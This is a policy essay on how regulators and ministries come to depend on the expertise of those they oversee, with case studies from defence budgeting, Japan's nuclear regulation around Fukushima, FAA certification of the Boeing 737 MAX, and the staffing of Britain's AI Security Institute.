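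O'Hanlon thought the commission would have had a better case if it had looked at the budgets of the army, navy and air force. The new strategy put competition with China and Russia first, but the services' spending plans had hardly changed. Larger budgets had let them buy a bit more of everything. This mismatch helps the commission's argument more than O'Hanlon allows, because it means nobody had made the services' plans follow the strategy.

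The commission described a likely reason in another part of its report. The Pentagon struggled to explain how its aims led to ways of fighting, then to particular capabilities, and finally to programmes and funding. The commission called for better analytical support so that the defence secretary could make hard choices. Civilians without that support can announce a new priority, but they will have difficulty showing that a particular programme does not serve it.

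### Questioning a cost and questioning a requirement

An example with invented numbers shows how much each link in this chain matters to someone reviewing a budget. A navy asks for six submarines at £1.5 billion each, £9 billion in total. It says it must keep two at sea at all times, and that each can be at sea only a third of the time because of maintenance and training.

| Question for the navy | What the reviewer has to know | If the answer changes | Saving |
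|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price fair? | What similar submarines cost | The price falls by 5% | £0.45 billion |
| Is each submarine available for only a third of the time? | How crews and maintenance work | It is available for 40% of the time, so five are enough | £1.5 billion |
| Why must two be at sea? | What the submarines are there to deter | One at sea is enough, so the navy needs three | £4.5 billion |

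A good accountant can challenge the price of a navy's submarines. Challenging the number requires some military knowledge, because it depends on the navy's figure for availability. Asking why two submarines must be at sea takes less technical knowledge and could save ten times as much as a lower price. But this is also the question on which reviewers can most easily make a disastrous mistake, since a country that needs two submarines on patrol and has only one may not discover the error until a crisis.

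A finance department that can only haggle over the price will therefore leave most of the money unexamined. It may even appear effective, because it can report saving £450 million on a fleet twice as large as the country needs.

When Argentina buys weapons, civilians can question more than the price. The joint staff first describes the weapon it needs and scores the models on the market in a formal request. Civilian advisers then examine the operational case, maintenance, financing, technology transfer and the diplomatic consequences of buying from a particular country. The civilians' preference usually prevails, and they give more weight to diplomacy while officers give more to performance. If officers give the chosen model too low a technical score, however, the process starts again. This protects the forces from a weapon that doesn't work, though officers still complained that their technical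 opinion was sometimes overridden for political reasons.

A reviewer can do little of this if the service controls the facts. In the Brazilian ministry's early years, according to Alves Pimenta, commanders could control what information reached the minister and could go directly to the presidency. Brazil's Congress also relied on the services for information, so a legislator who doubted that a submarine could spend only a third of its time at sea would have had to ask the navy.

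### Officers and accountants in the British ministry

Britain's defence ministry deliberately has officers and civilians work together on its finances. In November 2017 MPs questioned its leaders about this in a hearing published as the House of Commons Defence Committee's *MoD Annual Report and Accounts 2016-17* (2017). Cat Little, the new head of finance, had spent most of her career at a big four accountancy firm. She said the ministry had 2,500 finance staff. It also had about 200 qualified accountants in uniform, most of them in the army, and about 200 people in military capability teams who worked alongside her strategic finance staff.

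The committee's chair, Julian Lewis, quoted a 2015 report by the National Audit Office, which checks government spending. The auditors had found that military staff often spent only two to three years in a finance post, which eroded their teams' knowledge, and that few had formal financial qualifications.

As an example, Lewis said his committee had once asked the ministry what year it began including the cost of military operations in its figure for defence spending as a share of national income. Nobody there knew, though Britain could be spending 2.5% or perhaps only 2.2% depending on the answer. Little said she could see that the 2009 figure included operations, but she too had been unable to find a record of the decision. Frequent staff changes could cause this kind of gap in the ministry's knowledge, but so could poor record-keeping by civilians who stayed in their posts.

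Little defended mixing officers and civilians. She thought the ministry was very good at involving the people most affected by financial decisions, and that finance staff needed to understand the military consequences of a cut. Lieutenant General Mark Poffley, the deputy chief responsible for military capability, said that very few officers had professional financial qualifications and that commands had to take advice from people who did. He added that some commands lacked the right culture for this.

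The hearing offers stronger evidence of a shortage of financial expertise at the ministry than of fault among officers. Little said the ministry was too optimistic about how much it could spend in a year, and that its forecasts had missed the usual standard of being accurate to within 1% a year ahead. She also said the head office lacked the staff and time to do everything it should. Yet the ministry had to cut its civilian workforce by 30%. Sending every officer back to barracks would have left even fewer people to do the work.

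MPs also struggled to question costs. When they asked for the total cost of the F-35 fighter, the ministry's second-largest equipment programme, the ministry said that the 48 aircraft on order would cost £9.1 billion up to 2025 and an estimated £13 billion up to 2048, but gave no figure for the whole programme. Stephen Lovegrove, the ministry's top civil servant, said that any such figure might mislead people or weaken Britain's commercial position. Both concerns are reasonable for a programme lasting 50 years, but an MP without independent cost estimates could not tell whether the ministry was protecting its bargaining position or did not know what the aircraft would cost.

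### Civilians who cannot judge the claims

Some ministries have civilians who are independent of the services but rarely challenge them. In *Grasping the Defence nettle*, an opinion article about Australia, Seebeck (2024) argues that the military often captures ministers because its glamour and the gravity of its work impress them. Seebeck doesn't think former officers in civilian posts would help, because their old service expects loyalty from them. But civil servants have held back too. A former head of the defence department told a parliamentary inquiry that civilians did not comment on operational matters.

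That convention leaves the minister as the only civilian check on operations. Seebeck cites Bill Morrison, a defence minister in the 1970s, who said that one person could not gather independent information, check that officers had carried out a decision and assess the results. The article gives little detail about particular decisions, so it is better evidence of how a well-informed critic sees the problem than of how often it occurs. Seebeck proposes a civilian staff with enough military knowledge to question officers' assumptions and the minister's backing to do so.

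*Civil–military Dissonance* (Prakash, 2014) describes an Indian defence ministry staffed entirely by civilians, with the headquarters of the army, navy and air force outside it as subordinate offices. This made the ministry highly independent of the armed forces. But its civil servants were generalists and, according to Prakash, lacked the knowledge to examine critically whether the services needed many of the weapons they asked for.

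The officials usually stalled. A request had to pass through several departments, the ministry's finance division and then the finance ministry, and officials at each stage could send it back with more questions. Prakash describes delays of five to 25 years. An official who cannot tell a good request from a bad one has few better options, because approving everything wastes money and refusing everything leaves the forces without equipment. Stalling at least postpones the blame, but it delays sound requests as well as inflated ones.

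If Prakash is right, a ministry that had kept officers out still depended on the scientists and manufacturers whose work it was supposed to check. He says that the state's defence research organisation chose its own projects, often ones that the forces did not consider a priority, because the forces had no say and the civil servants did not know enough to object. He also says that state-owned arms factories claimed to be producing Indian weapons when they were assembling kits and building foreign designs under licence.

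Prakash is a former head of the Indian navy, and his main proposal would bring officers into the ministry and give them more influence, so he has an interest in blaming civil servants for delays. He doesn't examine how many of the stalled requests deserved to fail. He also described the ministry as it was in 2014, before India appointed its first chief of defence staff in 2020, a reform he said civil servants had blocked. But his diagnosis agrees with Mukherjee's research on India's civilian officials.

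Bringing in officers would give the ministry more military knowledge, but an admiral is not well placed to decide whether money should go to the navy or the army. Prakash himself wanted each service's requests to be justified against the others' claims. Career civilians who specialised in defence could have made that comparison. Prakash says India's civil servants rejected the idea because years spent in one field would have held back their most promising colleagues.

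## Scrutiny of technical claims in nuclear power and aviation

If a nuclear regulator stalls over a safety measure, the reactor usually keeps running without it, whereas an official who stalls over a weapon request they cannot judge delays the weapon. Japan's regulators had postponed several safety measures by 11 March 2011, when an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi power station off from the grid and a tsunami flooded most of its emergency power supplies. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could no longer cool the reactors, and nuclear fuel melted. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021), neither the utilities nor the regulator had assumed that a plant could lose all power or cooling for many hours.

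### Who staffed Japan's nuclear regulators

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated Japan's power reactors from 2001, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI promoted nuclear power at home and abroad and had the final say on reactor licences. From 2003 a separate public body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), supported NISA with inspections and technical work.

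The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes the researchers Wang and Chen, who wrote that Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) lacked full-time technical experts to draw up comprehensive rules and "depended largely on retired or active engineers" from companies in the industry. The active engineers were helping to write rules for the sector that employed them. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) also recruited experienced engineers from industry.

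The Japanese term *amakudari*, "descent from heaven", refers to private companies hiring retired senior officials, and *amaagari*, "ascent to heaven", refers to private-sector experts moving into government or advisory posts. The National Research Council accepts that government and industry often had to use each other's experts because nuclear expertise is hard to acquire. But it concludes that the two practices combined the interests of regulators and industry in a closed system that was difficult to improve.

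NISA's leaders did not stay long enough to make up for this. Morimoto and Sawada (2021) list six heads of NISA between January 2001 and August 2011 in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body*, a commentary first published in Japanese a few months after the accident. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms and their French counterparts serve six-year terms, while the heads of Sweden's regulator stayed for seven years on average. Many of NISA's staff had come from METI, which promoted the nuclear industry, or from other ministries, and could go back. NISA also borrowed engineers from the industry it regulated.

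A cabinet order reproduced by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications set the number of METI's nuclear safety inspectors at 163. Japan had more than 50 reactors, so this was about three inspectors per reactor, and they also had to cover other nuclear facilities.

The government tried to compensate by appointing academics to advisory committees and to the Nuclear Safety Commission, which carried out a second, independent review of each reactor. But according to Morimoto and Sawada, NISA based its reviews mostly on guides the commission had written for its own reviews. An error in a guide could therefore get past both reviews, an example of correlated error.

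The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, has a rule against this kind of dependence. It requires a regulator to have full-time staff who can either carry out safety reviews or judge reviews by outside experts. This is close to the test for expertise capture, and it allows a regulator to use as many outsiders as it likes if someone on its staff can tell when they are wrong.

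### A copied inspection manual

In 2011 the *Mainichi Daily News* filed information requests and obtained the manual that JNES had used to inspect nuclear fuel rods. It also obtained a draft by Global Nuclear Fuel Japan, the company that made the rods. The two documents were almost identical, down to the layout.

JNES had received the draft in September 2008 and used it that winter to inspect fuel for the Higashidori power station. The draft gave a minimum rod length three to five centimetres shorter than the figure the government already had, and JNES copied the error. JNES staff discovered this in February 2009, just before they reported the certification to the government. They later found that JNES had made the same mistake in three earlier inspections of the company's fuel, because the examiners had not closely checked the manual beforehand.

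JNES's deputy head of inspections, Masaharu Kudo, had first told the newspaper that JNES checked the company's data and wrote its own manual. When the newspaper obtained both documents, he admitted that they were the same but saw no problem. He said that JNES needed the manufacturer's data and that, although it could write manuals independently, "we'd be at it all day".

Checking a rod length against a figure in a government file does not require expertise in reactor physics. If Kudo was right that JNES could have written the manual, the examiners lacked time or care more than knowledge. But the result was the same as if they had been ignorant, because the company supplied the standard for judging its own product. A rod several centimetres too short could have passed. JNES's own staff did eventually find the error.

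In November 2011 JNES announced an independent inquiry into how it compiled its inspection documents. It planned to appoint legal experts known for a cautious approach to nuclear policy, and wanted a report by the end of the year. The inquiry also covered JNES's inspections at the Oi power station in 2009 and 2010, in which it had missed mistakes in the documents, and a uranium enrichment plant at Rokkasho, where the manufacturer Hitachi Zosen had not done the necessary tests in 2009. The Oi inspections suggest that JNES's careless use of documents extended beyond one fuel company.

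### The parliamentary commission's findings

Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), whose ten members held 900 hours of hearings, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The members included two doctors, two lawyers, a seismologist, a chemist, a diplomat and a resident of the affected area. Another member, the journalist Mitsuhiko Tanaka, had once helped to design reactor vessels but had left the industry long before. NAIIC had the legal power to demand documents and had to use it because NISA failed to respond to several requests.

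In its 2012 report, NAIIC concluded that a lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture and the postponement of regulations. It said that regulators let utilities apply rules voluntarily and asked about the utilities' intentions before introducing new rules. The full Japanese report described the relationship between regulator and regulated as reversed, partly because the utilities knew more.

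TEPCO's record shows how much a utility could hide from regulators. According to the National Research Council, the company has acknowledged 29 cases of falsified reports from 1988 to 1998, and fraud in safety inspections at Fukushima Daiichi in 1993 and 1994. The regulators learned of the falsified reports from an American engineer who had inspected the plant for a contractor, General Electric, rather than through their own checks.

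But several of the postponed measures concerned dangers that regulators already knew about. One was a "station blackout", in which a plant loses both its outside power supply and its emergency generators. Japan's 1977 design guide covered only short blackouts of about 30 minutes. In 1988 the United States began requiring protection against longer ones, and all its nuclear plants became able to withstand at least four hours. According to Morimoto and Sawada, Japan discussed a longer period but kept the 30-minute one, partly because its grid was reliable, and left any further protection to the utilities.

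NAIIC found that the regulator had told the utilities they did not need to consider a blackout, then asked them to write a report explaining why. The regulator had already decided and wanted arguments for its decision, whereas an agency that only lacked expertise might have asked the utilities whether a blackout was a serious risk. Morimoto and Sawada accept that a stricter rule might not have prevented the accident, but think it would have made the operators' response more secure.

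In 2006 NISA told utilities to check their plants against new seismic standards by 2009. Nuclear Engineering International reports that TEPCO submitted only incomplete interim reports in June 2009 and decided internally to put off the final ones until 2016. NISA's reviewers told the company that it still had a lot of work to do, but TEPCO had done none of that work on reactors 1 to 3 by March 2011. The reviewers had recognised the problem, but NISA failed to make TEPCO fix it.

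The evidence on tsunamis is more mixed. According to NAIIC, regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. Morimoto and Sawada write that some experts had reportedly objected to the assumed wave height, but that NISA had no formal procedure for handling such objections. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a rule can submit a written "differing professional opinion", which a panel must review, and can appeal if the panel rejects it.

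Better expertise might still not have produced an accurate estimate of the tsunami's height. Koshun Yamaoka, a seismologist who is now a commissioner of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, writes in its *Profile of Commissioners* that the 2011 earthquake far exceeded what he and other seismologists expected. But regulators could have required watertight doors or generators on higher ground without agreeing on the exact height of the wave.

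### Lack of knowledge or lack of will

NAIIC's account combines two explanations for NISA's failures. One is that NISA could not judge what the utilities told it. The other is that it belonged to a ministry that wanted reactors to keep running, so it had reasons not to act even when it knew better. The table applies both explanations to the main episodes, and its last column is a judgement based on the evidence above.

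| Failure | What the regulators knew | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| JNES used a faulty manual from a manufacturer | The government already had the correct rod length | Time and care |
| TEPCO falsified its reports | Nothing, until an outsider told them | Information |
| Protection against long blackouts stayed voluntary | The United States had required it since 1988 | Willingness to act |
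| TEPCO put off its earthquake checks | A lot of work remained | Willingness to enforce |
| Tsunami protection did not improve | A wave could cut off all power | Willingness, and perhaps expertise |

Yurman (2011) reports in *Turmoil at nuclear regulatory agencies in Japan and U.S* that two utilities, Shikoku Electric and Chubu Electric, said NISA had asked them to send employees to public meetings in 2006 and 2007 to support nuclear power. Chubu said NISA had also given it statements for its employees to read out. Hiring more engineers would not have prevented this, because NISA was promoting the industry on purpose.

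The two explanations may reinforce each other. Suppose TEPCO says it cannot finish its earthquake checks before 2016. To insist on an earlier date, NISA would need someone who can show that the work takes less time and is ready to defend that estimate against TEPCO's engineers. An agency without such people may find it easier to accept TEPCO's date, especially if its parent ministry wants it to. This would support NAIIC's claim that lack of expertise led to capture, even where NISA's staff had recognised the danger.

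NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, said that regulators must not excuse themselves by saying that they cannot match the operators' expertise or that the operators bear the primary responsibility for an accident. He made the comments at a 2012 hearing with Richard Meserve, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a Cabinet Secretariat document quotes them.

A highly competent regulator can also miss a serious fault, as Sweden's did. In July 1992 a safety valve at the Barsebäck power station opened by accident. The escaping steam broke up insulation, which partly blocked the inlet to an emergency cooling pump. Neither the Swedish regulator nor its counterparts in other countries had considered this possibility. Morimoto and Sawada recount that the Swedish regulator's director, who had run the plant's original safety review, asked the government to have outsiders examine the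 agency's competence. The reviewers included former American officials, French and Finnish nuclear experts and people from aircraft safety. They judged the agency's work to be high quality but found that it had not written down many of its procedures.

The director had the expertise to see why the mistake mattered and the standing to admit it. NISA accepted only a limited IAEA review in 2007 and had not arranged the follow-up by late 2011.

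### The Nuclear Regulation Authority and the no-return rule

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA is administratively part of the Environment Ministry, but five commissioners run it and it has more legal independence than NISA had.

The law that created the NRA also required the government to abolish JNES and bring its work inside the new regulator. Parliament considered the bill to do this in November 2013, according to a House of Representatives Environment Committee transcript, *衆議院環境委員会速記録（議事速報）* (2013). The merger followed in March 2014 and roughly doubled the NRA's staff. It put the technical specialists in the same organisation as the people who decided on licences, so the NRA no longer had to send its hardest questions to a separate body. But the merger could not by itself change where JNES's engineers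 had learned their trade, or their habit of working from companies' documents.

The new law also included a no-return rule, which bars NRA staff from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power. For the first five years, the law allowed exceptions for unavoidable reasons related to an employee's motivation or aptitude. Japan had used such a rule before, when it separated financial supervision from the Ministry of Finance. Morimoto and Sawada had recommended one for nuclear managers, because a regulator that lends its staff back to a ministry loses independence and experience. The National Research Council reports that the government was also taking steps to limit regulators' ability to look for jobs in the nuclear industry.

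The rule applies to officials who leave the NRA for a ministry that promotes nuclear power, but not to those who move from such a ministry to the NRA. Japanese newspapers reported in 2022 that officials who had begun their careers in METI held the top three posts in the NRA's secretariat. They could not easily return to promoting nuclear power, which removes the incentive to please their old colleagues, but they may keep the outlook they acquired at METI.

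The rule also does not stop secondees from returning to the organisations that lent them. Tomoyuki Sugiyama worked for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which researches nuclear power and operates facilities that the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) regulates. According to his NRA profile, he joined the regulator on secondment in 2014 and reviewed whether commercial reactors met the new rules on severe accidents. He was back at the agency by April 2016, and he has been an NRA commissioner since 2022. Another commissioner, Shinya Nagasaki, worked for Shikoku Electric for less than two years before spending more than three decades in universities.

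Sugiyama's career can support either side of the argument over borrowing staff. The NRA gained one of the country's leading experts on reactor fuel when it had to review many reactors under new rules, and he later returned with several more years of research experience. But he spent most of his career at a nuclear organisation that the NRA oversees.

### Secondees in the licensing department

The NRA also borrows staff from companies. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), which campaigns against nuclear power, reported in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (January 2026) that their number had risen significantly since 2012. It used official data on secondments from private companies to the government. Some of the secondees came from regulated companies and their subcontractors, and they worked in the licensing departments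 and regional offices as well as in research.

CNIC concedes that the share is not particularly high. The NRA had 1,064 employees in 2025, so every ten secondees would make up just under 1% of its staff. But as with the tax secondees at Britain's Treasury, a small total is little guide to who works on a particular decision. Secondees in the licensing departments attended meetings with regulated companies and published summaries of the meetings.

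Government rules forbid secondees to work on matters related to their own employer, or to hold a post in which they might grant it a licence. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an engineer from one utility may still make the same mistakes as the engineers at another utility whose work they review. A secondee from a subcontractor might also review a utility that is their employer's customer, unless officials interpret "related to" broadly enough to prevent it.

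CNIC objects to the arrangement in principle and does not identify a bad decision that a secondee made. The NRA also has reasons to recruit people with practical experience. An IAEA team that reviewed it in January 2016 praised Japan for quickly setting up an independent and transparent regulator, but urged the NRA to attract competent and experienced staff. Morimoto and Sawada wanted the new regulator to hire experts from private companies immediately, even without the usual civil service examination, and to promote them to senior posts. They recommended hiring these people directly, though, and thought that relying on staff loaned from other government organisations would hold back the regulator's expertise.

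The NRA's record of catching false claims by companies is a better test of it than its staffing figures. In 2020 its reviewers noticed that Japan Atomic Power had rewritten descriptions of rock samples from its Tsuruga site, where the NRA was assessing whether an active fault ran under a reactor. In November 2024 the NRA refused to let the reactor restart, its first such refusal under the post-Fukushima rules. The NRA did less well with Chubu Electric, which admitted in January 2026 that it might have selected earthquake data improperly for its Hamaoka plant. The NRA's reviewers had broadly accepted the company's estimate of earthquake shaking at the plant until an outside tip-off alerted them. The reviewers could evidently detect some manipulation in the documents they received, but not a misleading choice of data that the company had made before submitting them.

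### Delegation at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, delegates some of the checks required for government approval to manufacturers' own employees instead of relying on secondees. The FAA can choose which checks to delegate.

The FAA has delegated work to company engineers for decades. Until 2009, those engineers answered to FAA staff for this work. Under the system introduced that year, Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises the company as a whole, and the engineers report to company managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 people in its authorised unit, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

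The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down unnecessarily.

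Boeing claimed that pilots could cope with this. Much depended on the claim, because the permitted frequency of a failure depends on how bad its consequences would be:

| Consequence of the failure | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

In a fleet of 400 aircraft that flies 1.2 million hours a year, a failure at the highest rate allowed for "major" would occur 12 times a year, and one at the highest rate allowed for "catastrophic" about once in 830 years. A single failure must also never cause a catastrophe. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. If that assumption was wrong, the aircraft could not safely rely on a single sensor.

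### How the claim about MCAS passed

Two investigations traced what happened to this claim. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities produced the *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). The Democratic majority staff of the House of Representatives' transport committee, who had access to internal Boeing documents, wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

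According to the House report, Boeing had evidence against the assumption as early as 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and none of them told the FAA.

In 2013 Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. They noted that emphasising it as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training for the aircraft. They decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

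The original version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The international reviewers found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function and had spread the information about it across several documents.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work. The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, after a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on each. The crashes killed 346 people.

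The international reviewers concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess it independently. They also thought that FAA specialists would probably have demanded a closer examination of this new use of the stabiliser if they had known the details. If so, the FAA had people who could have judged the claim, but they lacked the relevant facts because of Boeing's choices and the FAA's own delegation. This is closer to information asymmetry than to expertise capture, although an office of 45 people might not have had time to use better information.

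In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA's own analysts calculated that without a fix to MCAS, the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. By then it had both the expertise and much of the information, so its decision resembles NISA's failure to enforce the earthquake checks. In another example from the House report, FAA specialists wanted the plane's rudder cables better protected against debris from an engine failure, but FAA managers sided with Boeing.

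### The defence of delegation and the reforms

American airlines became extremely safe while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work. No US passenger airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate that ending this delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an effective way to certify aircraft and that the FAA had followed its established process for the 737 MAX.

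The safety record is good evidence that delegation can coexist with safe flying, but weaker evidence for the system that Boeing used. Many of the aircraft in service during those years were certified before 2009, while delegated engineers still answered to the FAA. Airline safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. Both 737 MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so a count of accidents on US airlines leaves them out.

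The House report cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees authorised to carry out delegated checks. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees probably knew more about the aircraft than any FAA official could, but an overseer benefits from such knowledge only if employees can safely share it.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do delegated work and to assign them FAA advisers, and it forbids companies to interfere with those individuals. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond, the kind of assumptions that proved wrong in the 737 MAX, before it delegates certain work on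 critical new design features.

An expert panel set up by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against authorised employees through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs.

The FAA has also changed how much it delegates. In 2019 it took over Boeing's job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. It began returning part of this work in September 2025, when Boeing and the FAA started issuing certificates in alternate weeks. These certificates cover individual aircraft as they leave the factory, while the MCAS claim concerned the approval of a design. For design work, the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025, so in 2026 the company's employees still carry out checks on the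 FAA's behalf.

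## Where AI institutes and regulators get their experts

Like the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, governments that want to check AI companies have far fewer experts than the companies do. Several have responded by setting up institutes that test AI models themselves, and some of these have recruited heavily from the companies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. It reports that some analysts worry about the institutes' impartiality because of their close ties to industry.

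### Former company staff at Britain's institute

Britain's institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. It tests models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. In mid-2026 it said it had more than 100 technical staff, with experience in industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

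Other leaders came from government and academia. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the advisory board included the academic Yoshua Bengio. The institute does not say how many of its technical staff came from AI companies.

No public source appears to show anyone at the institute on secondment from an AI developer. The institute's description of its staff doesn't mention secondees, but organisations rarely describe employees' contracts on such pages, so this is only weak evidence that it has none. As far as is known, its industry experts are former employees of AI developers.

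Pay gives institute staff a strong reason to go back to the companies. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many turned down or left multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests both public spirit and an expectation of leaving.

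The institute is not short of money overall. It has had £66 million a year, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. It could get around its pay ceiling by borrowing people who stay on their employers' payrolls, as the US National Science Foundation did, but those employers might be the companies whose models it tests.

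Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders changed roles in 2026. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. By early October, 444's *Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026) was describing Irving as the lead researcher at another organisation, Resolution. Neither went back to an AI company, but with each move the institute lost some of the experience it had built up in less than three years.

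Henry de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* in November 2026 as the institute's directors. De Zoete had advised former prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI. Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* describes a later part-time job in which he advised the government on AI and was supposed to attract investment and help British technology companies grow.

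An institute's place in government can also create a problem, whether or not it borrows staff from industry. Until July 2026, Britain's institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which promoted the sector the institute was checking. Japan's old nuclear regulator was in the same position. The British government then dissolved DSIT, and the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. That separates it from the department in charge of technology investment, but the Cabinet Office serves the same ministers, who still want AI companies to invest in Britain.

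### What the chair had to sell

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor when the government appointed him in June 2023. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) describes how he and the department's top civil servant dealt with his investments. He held shares in four companies within the scope of his new job. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from those in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department considered it outside the institute's scope.

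The buyers paid what the shares had been worth when Hogarth became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened during his appointment, including anything he influenced. The New York Times reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. At that price, a £10,000 stake kept since then would be worth about £2.2 million, ignoring dilution from new shares.

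Hogarth also agreed not to pass on confidential information and to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest. He remained a partner in Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to take no part in its decisions on companies within the institute's scope and to have no direct economic interest in those companies.

This agreement is much more specific than a general promise to manage conflicts, but it covers only one person. AI companies often pay researchers partly in shares. If a researcher leaves OpenAI for the institute and keeps her shares, she could gain from a lenient test even if she never works in the industry again. Requiring her to sell them would remove that conflict, but it might also put off recruits who are already accepting a large pay cut.

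### The placements in the department responsible for AI

The closest British case to secondment from the AI sector was in DSIT, the department then responsible for AI policy. In March 2026, openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* revealed that three outside organisations had placed people there.

| Lender | Person placed | Lender's interest |
|---|---|---|
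| Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy | A senior policy adviser, for 11 months from November 2024 | It wants to sell AI tools to governments and relies on money from the founder of Oracle |
| Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation | A former senior official, for four months | It has the same founder as Oracle, which sells data systems to governments |
| Faculty, an AI software and consultancy company | A mid-level employee, for four months from October 2024 | It sells AI services to government departments |

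The Tony Blair Institute paid for its adviser Tom Westgarth to work on the government's plan for using AI to help the economy and public services. He said on his LinkedIn page that he had provided "strategic steer" on the plan's priorities. The think tank pointed out that he had announced the placement publicly at the time.

The think tank stood to benefit if the government took a favourable view of AI. Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva report in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* that Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, has donated or pledged £257 million to it. They also describe the think tank's new unit for developing AI tools, where the best-paid staff reportedly earn up to £370,000, more than twice the AI Security Institute's usual maximum salary. According to the New Statesman (2026), the think tank estimated in 2024 that AI could save the government £37 billion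 a year. If DSIT had wanted to check that estimate, one of its AI advisers would have been an employee of the think tank that produced it. This would be expertise capture only if nobody else in the department could have tested the figure, and the placement alone doesn't show whether anyone could.

openDemocracy reported that the Tony Blair Institute had hired a former official who had led a technical AI team in government, and had sent her straight back to her old job. She said the Ellison Institute had seconded her, only for a short period, to help move her team into DSIT and hand over to an interim replacement. She then became head of AI at the Tony Blair Institute.

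A short handover by the person who knows the team best is one of the more defensible uses of a secondee. But Britain has rules to stop former officials from using their connections to lobby old colleagues, and openDemocracy called her return a potential loophole in them. A former official who rejoins her old team while working for a new employer can influence her colleagues from inside, without having to lobby them.

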